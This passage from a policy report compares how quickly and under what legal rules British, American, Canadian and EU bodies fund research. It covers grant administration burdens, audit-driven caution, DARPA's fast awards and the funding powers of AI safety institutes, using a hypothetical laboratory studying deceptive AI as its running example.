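A court has more power over a particular award, because in a judicial review it can quash an unlawful decision and make the funder decide again. But the claimant must have a sufficient interest in the matter and apply promptly, normally within three months at most.

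### How much time do researchers lose?

The best-known figures on the burden of American grant rules come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork. In 2005, 2012 and 2018, it asked lead researchers on federal grants to estimate how they divided their time on those projects. Their estimates for administration and other grant requirements averaged 42 per cent in the first two surveys and 44 per cent in the third. More than 13,000 researchers answered in 2012 and more than 11,000 in 2018.

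These percentages include the time researchers spend writing proposals and progress reports, which a private foundation would also want. They also cover only the time set aside for federal projects, which excludes a professor's other work, such as teaching and running a department. It is therefore misleading to quote them, as people sometimes do, as the burden of regulation.

The surveyed researchers estimated the percentages from memory instead of keeping diaries. In 2012 only about a quarter of those invited took part, and those frustrated by forms had more reason to answer. The most overloaded researchers may also have been too busy to reply, which would bias the result the other way. The three surveys agree closely, but they used similar methods, so they could share the same errors.

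In September 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*. It contains 53 options for reducing the burden, in areas from grant applications to animal research. The committee wanted agencies to use the same requirements where possible, match the rules to the risk and make more use of technology. It presented options rather than ranked recommendations, so a government could adopt the cheap and popular ones and leave the difficult ones.

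Some of this would help the deception team, which might otherwise give several agencies the same information in different formats. But it might not make an NSF programme officer more willing to fund a strange idea. The surveys measured researchers' time, and an official can be cautious even about projects with very little paperwork.

### Are officials afraid of auditors?

Checking could plausibly make funders cautious. An auditor may ask an official why she funded a project that failed, but if she rejects one that would have transformed the field, probably nobody will ever know. British accounting officers have a further reason to prefer decisions they can easily defend, because they answer personally to Parliament.

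The NAO's report on UKRI contains some evidence that funders are cautious. UKRI's official policy for research grants is to take an "open" to "bold" attitude to risk, which means accepting a high chance of failure for the chance of a high reward. The NAO asked 22 staff, whom UKRI had identified as key decision-makers, how UKRI behaved in practice. Seventeen chose "cautious" or "minimalist", four chose "open" and one chose "bold". Fourteen of the 22 said that UKRI had never told them its policy on risk in research grants.

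Most of the 22 people the NAO surveyed had not heard what UKRI's policy on risk was, which matters because UKRI itself had named them as the people applying it. But the survey was tiny for an organisation that assessed 28,866 applications in 2023–24, and the NAO asked for impressions and did not check how risky the funded projects were.

The NAO also held focus groups with 14 decision-makers, who described several barriers to taking risks. They worried about the reputational effects of contentious projects. They said tight budgets made people less willing to accept failure, which is consistent with UKRI funding only 22 per cent of the applications it assessed that year. They also thought academics were averse to risk and might carry this into peer review. Some said UKRI took risks when choosing what to fund but not when choosing whom to fund.

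The NAO's account does not list fear of audit among the barriers. This is only weak evidence against the theory that checking makes funders cautious, because officials might hesitate to tell auditors that they fear audit. Worry about reputation could also include worry about a critical audit report, as well as about newspapers, ministers and angry scientists. In a separate staff survey, 17 per cent of UKRI respondents felt they could not make a mistake without someone holding it against them, but this could be a problem with managers as easily as with auditors.

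The NAO recommended that UKRI find out by April 2026 what was stopping staff from taking bolder decisions. It wrote that most of the benefit of research comes from a few outstanding successes, so one failed project does not prove that the funder made a poor decision. The NAO also gave a clean opinion on the accounts of ARIA, which funds riskier research than most of UKRI does.

But the NAO also made demands that staff may find easier to act on. It criticised UKRI for having no specific, measurable objectives with deadlines. The Independent's *Watchdog’s investment body findings prompt concern over UK research ‘leadership’* reports that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, repeated that criticism. Managers can count papers and spin-off companies within three years, but some breakthroughs take fifteen. Badly chosen targets could therefore discourage the bold projects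 that the NAO wants UKRI to support.

The NAO also wanted better protection against fraud. In 2023–24 UKRI identified £4.6 million of fraud and prevented £13.5 million, but recovered only £80,000. Two of the six posts in its counter-fraud team were vacant in March 2025. The NAO argues that good controls make bold funding easier, because officials and the public can trust that the money goes where it should. An audit office would be expected to say that, but the argument is sound if the controls are used to detect fake invoices and don't affect which research is funded.

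Better evidence that audits change officials' behaviour comes from ordinary government purchasing. In *Distortion by Audit*, the economists Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz compared Chilean public bodies just above and just below a cut-off that affected their chance of being audited. After an audit, the bodies used fewer competitive auctions and made more direct purchases. Auctions had more rules for auditors to check, which gave them more chances to find a mistake. Officials responded by avoiding auctions, even though they were the more open procedure.

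A research funder might react similarly, for example by avoiding an unusual type of agreement because auditors would question it. But funding research differs from buying office supplies, and the Chilean study did not test whether auditors discourage risky science. A test would have to compare the projects chosen by recently audited research offices with those chosen by similar offices that had not been audited recently. So far, there is modest evidence that UKRI's staff think it is cautious, but the evidence that auditors are the reason is mostly anecdotal. It would also be hard to separate fear of audit from fear of the law, since much of an auditor's job is to check whether officials followed the law.

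### The DARPA director and her former company

In 2005, Regina Dugan founded RedXDefense, which developed ways to detect explosives. She became DARPA's director in July 2009. She said publicly that she had withdrawn from any decision affecting the company's finances, but RedX had received $1.75 million from DARPA since her appointment, according to Computerwoche's *DARPA director goes to Google but probes continue*. She did not necessarily arrange the payments, since RedX was already working on a DARPA project when she arrived.

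In March 2011 a committee of the House of Representatives asked for documents, and *Wired* reported that RedX owed Dugan $250,000. Two months later the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. His staff interviewed Dugan and 33 other witnesses. According to POGO, the inspector general also began a series of audits of how DARPA chose and managed its awards.

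The DoD Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* upheld only one allegation, that Dugan had used her position to endorse a product, service or enterprise. She had briefed senior defence officials on how to defeat roadside bombs, using material from RedX's sales presentations, including its slogan and the results of trials with its products. She rarely named the products, but the inspector general concluded that she had implied they worked, which broke the department's ethics regulation. He found no evidence that she had asked anyone to consider RedX or that her briefings had brought the company new revenue.

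Dugan did not dispute whom she had briefed or what she had shown them. She replied that she had asked for ethics advice and followed it exactly, and that she had never explicitly endorsed the company. The inspector general stood by his conclusion but recommended no action, because she had left for Google in March 2012. DARPA said the investigations were unrelated to her departure. The inspector general released the report in August 2014, fifteen months after finishing it, according to Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014).

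This was a fairly minor breach, and the investigation was too slow to affect Dugan's time in office. But the other safeguards would probably have missed it. Her withdrawal from decisions about RedX did not stop her from promoting its ideas to generals. A rival company could have protested against a contract, but it would not have seen the slides. Somebody outside the agency needs the power to read the emails, because DARPA hires people who know an industry well, and they will often arrive with old colleagues, former employers and favourite theories.

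### The priority lane for protective equipment

In March 2020 the British government began buying personal protective equipment (PPE) for health workers without the usual competitive bidding. It awarded more than a thousand direct contracts worth £14 billion. Officials set up a High Priority Lane, soon known as the VIP lane, for offers that ministers, members of parliament and senior officials referred to them.

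Two campaigning organisations, Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts with three suppliers. The contracts were worth £702 million in total, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Use of VIP lanes in government PPE procurement unlawful, High Court finds*. The High Court's *Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2022) gives the individual sums, the largest being £252.5 million for masks from Ayanda Capital. Ayanda and a second supplier, PestFix, had gone through the VIP lane, according to CMS's *Court rules operation of “VIP” procurement lane unlawful but refuses declaratory relief*.

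On 12 January 2022 Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled that the government had run the lane unlawfully, because it did not treat comparable offers alike. A minister's referral did not justify favouring one offer over a similar one that a stranger had sent through the public website. Halliday and Sammour (2022), two of the claimants' barristers, write that she found a breach of the duty of transparency as well as equal treatment. The passage from her conclusion quoted in Good Law Project's *High Court finds Government PPE ‘VIP’ lane for politically connected suppliers ‘unlawful’* (2022) mentions only equal treatment.

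She did not rule that buying without a competition was unlawful. The regulations allowed direct awards in an emergency, and the government argued that the duty of equal treatment therefore did not apply. She disagreed, writing that "dispensing with a competition does not justify arbitrary or unfair selection criteria" where several suppliers could meet the need. She rejected the claims that the government had failed to give adequate reasons and that its choices were irrational, even for some equipment that did not meet the health service's requirements.

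The judge refused the campaigners the formal declaration they wanted because she thought it highly likely that the same suppliers would have won the contracts if the government had acted lawfully. She found that the government had acted unlawfully, but she did not cancel any contracts, order any money to be repaid, or find that anyone had been corrupt.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later examined the whole system. Its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) blames the lane on a lack of preparation rather than bad intentions, and concludes that no government should repeat it. Governments across the UK bought about £15 billion of PPE, inside and outside the lane, and almost £10 billion of it was wasted. Knight's *Covid PPE frenzy squandered almost £10billion of taxpayers' money, damning inquiry finds* reports that more than half of the lane's contracts had performance problems, compared with 39 per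 cent of the others. The two groups may have differed in what they supplied and when, so the referrals may not explain the whole gap.

The Covid inquiry found no evidence of cronyism or corruption in the final decisions on contracts. But 15 of the 32 people who referred successful offers had links to the then-governing Conservative Party, and none had links to any other party, according to Nation.Cymru's *Covid PPE procurement saw ‘vast’ £10 billion waste, inquiry finds*. A lawyer for bereaved families said the inquiry had failed to call crucial witnesses. The inquiry has held back its chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, while a criminal investigation continues.

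Campaigners who challenge such a contract in court can lose, and may not get a hearing on the merits. In October 2022 another judge dismissed every part of Good Law Project's challenge to contracts for antibody tests. Lewis (2022), a barrister who has acted for the government against the group, reports that the judge also found the group had no standing to sue. Outsiders also need to know that a contract exists before they can challenge it. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the government had broken the law by publishing its pandemic contracts late. The judge said that prompt publication would have let the claimants raise questions with the NAO or through MPs, according to Irish Legal News' *UK: Hancock acted unlawfully by failing to publish details of Covid-19 contracts*.

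Officials have more legitimate reasons to prefer one research proposal over another than they do with PPE, because two proposals on AI deception probably differ in ways that two boxes of masks may not. Suppose a minister recommends the British deception laboratory to DSIT, which then pays it to build a detector without holding a competition. The Procurement Act 2023 still requires the department to treat suppliers alike unless a difference between them justifies doing otherwise. The laboratory's sole access to the model would be such a difference, but the minister's enthusiasm would not.

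## How long does each route take, and how much of the delay is legal?

DARPA promised researchers in its AI Exploration program a signed agreement within 90 days of a public call, and Project MAC waited roughly as long for its money in 1963. An ordinary American research grant takes most of a year from call to award. Most of the rules require an agency to complete some task, and very few impose a waiting period, so the law accounts for less of this difference than one might expect from the number of rules.

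### What the published figures measure

The figures below are hard to rank because funders measure different parts of the process. NSF counts from the application deadline to the division director's decision, which leaves out the weeks its grants office then needs. DARPA counts from the day it posts a call to the signed agreement.

| Route | Period measured | Time | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
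| NIH research grant | Application deadline to earliest start | 7 to 10 months | Long-standing calendar | Schedule |
| NSF grant | Application deadline to the division's decision | 6 months, plus about 30 days for the grants office | 2023 guide | Target |
| NSF RAPID award | Invitation to first awards on the coronavirus | Weeks | 2020 | Chosen example |
| Defense Department contract or order | Solicitation to award | About 1 month | Fiscal 2022 | Median, mostly not for research |
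| Air Force small-business research award | Evaluation and award | Up to 6 months | Undated | Official's description |
| DARPA AI Exploration (other transaction) | Call to signed agreement | 90 days | 2018 to 2025 | Target |
| DARPA Disruptioneering (other transaction) | Call to award | 120 days | 2026 | Target |
| UKRI engineering or physical sciences grant | Application to decision | 6 months | Recent calls | Target |
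| ARIA's AI Scientist call | Call to award | Probably under 6 months | 2025–26 | Chosen example |

Under NIH's calendar, applications for new standard grants are due on 5 February, reviewers meet in June or July, and an advisory council meets in August or October, so the project can start in September or December. A team that has to revise and resubmit waits at least one more cycle. NSF aims to decide on proposals within six months but does not always do so, and for many years its formal goal was to decide three-quarters of them in that time. Its guide sets no deadline for RAPID awards. NSF invited RAPID proposals on the new coronavirus in early March 2020 and made the first awards within weeks, but few subjects get that much attention from the whole agency.

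The Defense Department's median is a poor guide to research because GAO calculated it for both contracts and orders above the small-purchase limit, and an order under an existing contract skips most of the work of awarding a new one. Among 129 weapons-related contracts that GAO examined in 2018, the time from solicitation to award ranged from less than a month to more than four years. The Air Force's small-business research programme is a closer comparison. It commonly took up to six months to evaluate proposals and make awards, according to Executive Gov, although it once issued more than 100 contracts in 40 hours. The 40 hours presumably covered only the last step, since 279 companies had to write proposals first.

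In Britain, UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council aims to assess a standard grant application within six months. The university must then accept the offer and hire people. ARIA launched its AI Scientist call in October 2025 and reported funding 12 projects in the year to March 2026. If it signed all 12 agreements in that year, the process took six months at most. ARIA's headline objectives for the year covered launching programmes, managing them actively and running its operations well, but included no target for the speed of awards.

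The EU regulation that established Horizon Europe generally gives the Commission five months from the application deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant agreement, with exceptions for some parts of the programme. These limits force the Commission to hurry at the end, but eight months is still a long time for a two-year AI project.

### DARPA's AI Exploration awards

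DARPA started its Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) scheme in July 2018, modelling it on an earlier one called Disruptioneering. According to DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the agency wanted work to start within three months of a call. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019) describes how it planned to meet that target.

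Each call covered one narrow topic and stayed open for at least 30 days. Applicants had to read a model agreement before applying and use DARPA's templates for the technical plan, the price and the administrative paperwork. A team that wanted different terms marked up the model and sent it in with the proposal. If a team sent no changes, DARPA assumed it accepted the terms in principle. DARPA could end negotiations with any team that had not signed by day 90.

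The agreement was an other transaction for a prototype, worth up to $1 million including any contribution from the recipient. It began with a feasibility study of three to nine months. DARPA could add a proof of concept lasting nine to 15 months, but the two together were not expected to exceed 18 months. DARPA could therefore commit to a small first phase and decide on the rest later, which makes a quick decision less risky.

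DARPA paid fixed sums for completed milestones, so recipients might not get any money when they signed an agreement. A university could cover salaries until the first payment, but a small non-profit might have to borrow.

The exemption from procurement law helped less than one might expect. DARPA noted in the 2019 announcement that the 45-day response period in the purchasing regulations did not apply, so a 30-day call saved 15 days. The exemption probably saves some companies more time at the end of the process. Nuckols (2025) explains in *DARPA Contracting* that DARPA's procurement contracts reimburse costs and require an accounting system in which the Pentagon's auditors have found no material deficiencies. A start-up without such a system could lose months, but a large university will usually have one already. The templates, the model agreement and the cut-off date needed no special legal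 power, and an agency could use all of them for grants.

Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, said in 2019 that teams had 30 days to respond and that DARPA made awards within 60 days of that deadline. He said a graduate student could take part in a proposal and have the money within three months of starting a degree. Asymmetric Dialogue's *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit* (2019), a reposted press article, also reports that the agency had awarded about $50 million since the previous September, which implies at least 50 awards, given the ceiling of $1 million each.

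This is good evidence that the scheme worked on a reasonable scale, but it comes from a senior official describing his own agency's process, and it does not list award dates. The cut-off also makes the target easier to meet on paper. If DARPA selected 60 teams, signed with 50 by day 90 and dropped the other ten, every award would be on time, even though a sixth of the selected teams would have received nothing.

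The 90 days also exclude the work done before the call. DARPA wrote in 2019 that the scheme would take it from "idea inception" to exploration in fewer than 90 days. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which covers the sister scheme, defines "idea inception" as the date the agency posts the notice. By then, a programme manager may already have spent months developing the topic and persuading an office director to pay for it.

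Disruptioneering has become slower than DARPA hoped. In *Disruptioneering* (2017), DARPA set an initial target of making awards in less than 90 days and planned to cut it to fewer than 75. The target is now 120. DARPA now also assesses the foreign ties of senior researchers before it signs agreements for fundamental research. That may account for some of the extra time, though calls can also stay open for up to 60 days, twice the minimum for an AI Exploration call. DARPA's *Disruptioneering acquisition technique to make awards in fewer than 120 days* lists a call published on 14 October 2026, with proposals due on 14 December. To meet the target, DARPA would have to make those awards by 11 February 2027, which leaves 59 days for review and negotiation, almost exactly what AI Exploration allowed.

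It is unclear whether AI Exploration still runs. The announcement posted in December 2024 kept the $1 million ceiling and, according to OrangeSlices AI, the 90-day aim. It closed on 4 December 2025, according to SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024). In May 2026 DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* still described the calls in the present tense, but the page is old, so this is weak evidence that the scheme is still running. DARPA has also begun AI Forge, a forum through which universities, companies and government will fund and manage fast university-led projects. The agency has not said that AI Forge replaces AI Exploration.

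Even if DARPA reopens AI Exploration, the American deception team would have to shorten its two-year plan to 18 months and present its detector as a step towards a military prototype. It would also need a call on a suitable topic, since DARPA did not accept proposals outside its calls. The 30-day window favours prepared applicants, because DARPA warned in 2019 that some parts of the submission process, such as registering for an identification number, could take up to a month. A new AI safety organisation that first heard of the scheme when the call appeared might not finish registering before the deadline.

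### ARIA's three-month battery

In ARIA's latest annual report, chief executive Kathleen Fisher writes that a team developing systems to observe the Arctic went from a concept to a field-ready battery prototype in three months. She says this could have taken up to four years "under traditional funding routes", and describes the difference as tenfold.

The three months are the time the team took to turn a concept for a battery into a battery. ARIA was already funding the team, which got help from Amodo Design, an engineering firm that ARIA pays to build equipment for its researchers. The three months included no call for proposals, review or negotiation over the team's original award, so they are not comparable to DARPA's 90 days.

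Funding arrangements may still have contributed to the result. A university group with an ordinary grant might have had to apply for more money and wait for a decision before it could hire battery engineers, whereas ARIA had hired them in advance. If that saved the team a second application, another funder could get the same benefit by keeping a workshop under contract.

The four-year figure is harder to accept. Fisher does not identify a comparable project that took that long, and "up to" makes four years the top of a range. Cutting 48 months to three would also be a sixteenfold improvement, not a tenfold one. Elsewhere in the report, ARIA says that Amodo supports more than 55 teams and speeds up their research by as much as 12 months. The battery project would have gained up to 45 months, so it probably went unusually well and is being compared with an unusually slow alternative.

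### An ordinary grant, stage by stage

NSF's guide for applicants gives a fairly typical timetable: about 90 days for researchers to prepare a proposal after an announcement, six months for review and 30 days for the grants office. Adding two weeks for the university to accept the award and open an account brings the total to 314 days. The two weeks are an assumption, as are the estimated minimums in the last column, except those for the call.

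| Stage | Ordinary length | Source of the requirement | Legal minimum, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call open | 90 days | Regulation: normally 60 days, and at least 30 unless the need is urgent. The rest is habit | 30 to 60 |
| Review | 180 days, including the division's approval | Regulation requires merit review and a statute protects NSF's two criteria. The length is habit | 10 to 30 |
| Approval | Mostly within the 180 days | NSF policy for the division director, executive order for the political appointee | 2 to 10 |
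| Checks and negotiation | 30 days | Statute and regulation require the checks. The length is habit | 5 to 15 |
| University's sign-off | 14 days | Statutes, regulations and executive orders lie behind the certifications. Internal approval is habit | 3 to 14 |
| Total | 314 days | | 50 to 129 |

On these figures, an agency that did only what the law required would need 50 to 129 days, or 16 to 41 per cent of the ordinary timetable. The other 185 to 264 days come from habit and workload. DARPA's 90-day target for AI Exploration falls within the legal range, so NSF could in principle match it with an ordinary competitive grant, without an other transaction agreement or a new exemption from Congress.

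The call for proposals is the only stage at which the rules make everyone wait, and agencies usually allow more time than they must. For example, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research on groups of cooperating AI systems, went out on 10 June, with short abstracts due on 30 June. Full proposals were due on 25 August, according to Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026), so the call was open for 76 days. The grant rules would have allowed a 30-day call, and the older procurement rule a 45-day one.

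DARPA had a sensible reason to take longer, because a discouraging answer to an abstract can save a team from writing a long proposal that will fail. DARPA tries to answer abstracts within 30 days, according to Grantable's copy of another DARPA call. On that timetable, a team whose abstract arrived on the last day would have heard by 30 July and had 26 days to finish the full proposal. No statute requires abstracts, but dropping them to shorten the call would waste more of researchers' time.

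Review takes the longest, and few legal rules govern its length. Two experts could read a 15-page proposal and write their opinions in a day or two. The rest of the six months goes to finding reviewers, waiting for them, convening a panel and comparing proposals that arrived together. A programme officer may also hold a good proposal until the agency knows its budget. The estimate of 10 to 30 days assumes that reviewers are available and that the officer has little other work.

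The time needed for approval is the least certain. A division director who knows the field can agree in an afternoon. The appointee's review under the 2025 order could take a day, but one appointee with hundreds of awards to check could hold up all of them. The order requires the review but sets no minimum period, so such a delay would come from staffing and attention.

Most NSF grants involve almost no negotiation, since the agency offers standard terms that universities know. Negotiation matters more for contracts and other transactions. Nuckols says that DARPA wants to minimise or eliminate it. After choosing a proposal, the agency may still do what it calls "fact-finding", such as asking for evidence of salaries and suppliers' quotes. A team that includes these documents in its proposal will very likely get its award sooner. Nuckols says that one DARPA office commits to making small exploratory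 awards, called seedlings, within 30 days of telling a team it has won, if the team accepts a preset list of conditions.

Universities add delays of their own. Many want to see a proposal about a week before the funder's deadline, and after an award they may need to set up an account, approve the use of human subjects or sign an agreement with a partner. Some of these steps keep the university from breaking federal rules. But the Uniform Guidance generally lets a university start spending on a research project up to 90 days before the award begins, at its own risk. A rich university might accept that risk for the deception team, though a small non-profit probably could not.

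The range of 50 to 129 days applies to a competitive grant. An EAGER award needs no new call, so its range, without the first row of the table, is 20 to 69 days. The minimum is higher at NIH because the two required votes take place at meetings that normally require at least 15 days' public notice. By statute, an advisory council must meet at least three times a year, and most meet about that often, so an application can wait months for a vote that takes minutes. NIH could schedule more meetings, or let council members vote early on strong applications, as some of its institutes already do.

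A rival's protest can delay a procurement contract by up to 100 days, but most awards never face one. In Britain, no general statute sets a minimum length for a grant call or a review, so UKRI's six months are due almost entirely to policy and workload, as is whatever time ARIA takes.

These minimums apply to a single project that everyone treats as urgent, and an agency could not handle all its applications that way. NSF receives tens of thousands of proposals a year and relies on outside reviewers who have other jobs. To give each team an answer within a month, it would need more programme officers, fewer proposals or less careful reviews. DARPA avoided much of this problem by publishing narrow calls, limiting awards to $1 million and judging each proposal on its own merits instead of ranking them.

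## Which of these powers do AI safety institutes have?

A government AI safety institute would need the legal power to fund research before it could copy DARPA's narrow calls and small awards. Britain, the United States, Canada and the European Union have each set up a body to study the risks of advanced AI. None of these bodies is a legal person separate from its parent organisation, so none can sign a grant in its own name. They also lack exemptions like ARIA's. To fund outside research, each must use its parent's powers or find another funder.

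### Who signs a British grant?

The UK government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers needed no act of Parliament for any of this, because AISI is a unit of DSIT. A later minister could also merge or close it without one, whereas ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulation before 2032.

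Under DSIT's published standard agreement for its AI alignment grants, an AISI research lead manages the grant from day to day, but a DSIT official with authority to commit the department's money signs the agreement. The agreement relies on section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, the same general power that any other DSIT official would use to fund research. The government's grants standard, Treasury controls and freedom of information law therefore apply to AISI as they do to the rest of the department.

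DSIT will not pay anything until the Treasury has approved the grant. The agreement lets DSIT waive this condition in writing, but a waiver would only affect the recipient and could not release DSIT from the Treasury's rules.

DSIT reviews each grant monthly, while ARIA does so quarterly. DSIT may change the project's scope or budget on reasonable notice, but the university may not change the project. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. DSIT shortened this period for these grants from the three months in its standard terms. ARIA gives 60 days' notice before it stops paying. An American university can dispute whether its grant "no longer" serves an agency's priorities, but the British agreement contains no such test. DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of dismissing staff when a project ends early.

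The university owns what it invents, and DSIT gets a free, permanent licence to use the results in other projects. DSIT and the National Audit Office may audit the grant for up to seven years after it ends. The agreement bans paid lobbying but expressly allows researchers to publish their results and give evidence to parliamentary committees.

### The Alignment Project

The agreement was written for the Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant programme. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend, without unintended harmful behaviour. AISI opened the programme to universities, non-profits and companies worldwide on 30 July 2025, with £15 million from public and private funders. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, ARIA, the AI company Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

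*The Alignment Project* (2025), the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) listing on the government's grants website, gave applicants six weeks to send a short expression of interest. It then allowed one week for shortlisting and four weeks for shortlisted teams to write full applications. AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November, 98 to 112 days after the call opened. That would have been close to DARPA's 90-day target for a signed agreement.

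The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how it selected proposals for funding in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI scientists, called research sponsors, judged the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor, who could suggest changes to the methods, aims and budget. A separate panel assessed the finished applications, and a selection board made the funding decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel because AISI did not want them to argue for proposals they had helped to write.

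Sponsors could therefore openly help researchers write their proposals, which a colleague had warned Licklider not to do. But a sponsor could not fund the result. The programme gave government scientists a lot of influence over a project's shape, but people who had not worked on it made the final choice.

Applications had to pass five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Some of the funders could add their own scoring. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they had less information about the decision than a team that NSF turns down.

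On 20 February 2026 the government announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and an unstated sum from Microsoft, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a DSIT press release. If the projects received all the money, the average award would be about £450,000.

The announcement came 205 days after the call opened and three months after the last planned decision date. Going by these public dates, the programme took about as long as an ordinary UKRI grant. The decisions may not have been late, because AISI may have told the winners privately and held the news for that week's AI summit in India. New donors, Treasury approval or negotiations with universities could also have taken time.

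DSIT promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), still gave that date in March. By August AISI's website *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed. AISI called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" without explaining why, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A laboratory that had spent the spring preparing a proposal had no legal claim to a second round.

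### Could the deception laboratory have used it?

The British deception laboratory would have been eligible. AISI told applicants that they could study deception, and the laboratory's £300,000 request was well within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. The study's two-year length would have been a bigger problem, because AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Another member of the group would probably have had to pay for it.

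AISI did not explain the short limit, but the government's financial year may be part of the reason. DSIT can reclaim money that a recipient has not spent by 31 March, and a four-month project starting in early December would end around then. ARIA, with its multi-year settlement, can sign longer agreements.

Suppose the laboratory had shortened its study to six months, at £50,000 a month. DSIT normally pays monthly in arrears. The laboratory would claim its January costs in mid-February, and DSIT would have 30 days to pay after approving the claim. By mid-March the laboratory could have spent £125,000 and received nothing. A university could manage this, but a small non-profit might need a loan or the single advance payment that AISI said it would consider in exceptional cases.

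Companies faced different terms. The £315,000 limit on minimal financial assistance applied to any applicant that sold goods or services on a market. Private members of the group could also invest in a company in return for shares, so a start-up selling the laboratory's detectors might have received investment instead of a grant. The programme also offered up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

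### AISI's smaller schemes and its agreement with ARIA

AISI had run two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. It ran the first, Systemic Safety Grants, with UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council and its business innovation agency (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, 2024). The scheme funded research on how AI might disrupt systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, a total of at most £4 million.

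The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable of eight to ten weeks from application to decision, with monthly payments in arrears. But the government's listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, allows up to 12 weeks for each of two decisions and provides for payment only at the end of the project.

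Both schemes were too small for the deception laboratory's £300,000 study. They show that AISI can run a grant programme, alone or with another agency, if DSIT accepts the terms.

In July 2025 AISI signed a collaboration agreement with ARIA. ARIA lists it among the year's milestones but does not describe its terms, and the text does not appear to be public. The agreement may cover ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project, which ARIA joined the same month. It could also cover shared research, since ARIA's spending on mathematics for safe AI, which includes Safeguarded AI, rose from £2.3 million in 2024–25 to £14.6 million in 2025–26. Anyone could ask DSIT for the text under the Freedom of Information Act.

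The agreement cannot extend ARIA's exemptions to AISI, because Parliament attached them to ARIA. ARIA can use them for awards it makes, but the usual departmental rules apply to awards DSIT signs, even if ARIA's scientists suggested the project.

### CAISI has powers it rarely uses

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As in Britain, the executive did this without a new statute. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2024 that would have given the institute its own legal basis, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

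CAISI therefore depends on NIST's powers, which are fairly broad. NIST's founding statute lets it make contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and cooperative research arrangements, but does not expressly mention other transactions. Congress has let the Commerce Department use other transactions for its semiconductor programmes, which NIST helps to run, but that power would not extend to a study of deceptive language models.

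If CAISI wanted to fund the American deception team, NIST could give the university a grant. NIST's statute does not require outside peer review, so a CAISI scientist could have more influence over the choice than an NIH official. But NIST's grants officer would sign the grant, which would be subject to the Uniform Guidance, the Commerce Department's own grant rules, and the 2025 order on review by political appointees.

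The institute's budget is a tighter limit. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, enough for only 33 studies the size of the deception project even if the institute had spent nothing on staff, computing or offices.

CAISI has mostly worked with companies and tested models itself, and it is not known for making grants, but NIST has made some related awards. In 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on measuring and testing AI. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two AI centres with MITRE, one on manufacturing and one on protecting infrastructure from cyberattack. These awards show that NIST can fund outside AI research on a useful scale when its leaders choose to.

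CAISI's other main instrument is the *cooperative research and development agreement*, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project, but it cannot give its partner money. The partner may pay the laboratory. A CRADA could not cover a doctoral student's stipend, but it could help CAISI and the deception team test their detectors on a company's unreleased model. The company might agree because NIST can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

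### Canada's intermediary and the EU's tender

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same abbreviation as the American centre) in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute belongs to the federal industry department, which makes grants and similar payments under Canada's rules on transfer payments. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, leads the government-directed work. For research that scientists propose themselves, the department pays CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that has run Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017.

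CIFAR received about C$27 million of the institute's money, and in 2025 it chose ten one-year projects worth about C$100,000 each. The department's project managers did not have to choose between applicants, and the winning scientists dealt with an organisation that already knew the field. But C$100,000 would pay for much less than the full deception study, so the team would have had to start with a smaller experiment.

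The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so it needs ways to test whether companies' models are dangerous. The Financial Regulation generally requires the Commission to hold a competition to choose a laboratory to develop these tests.

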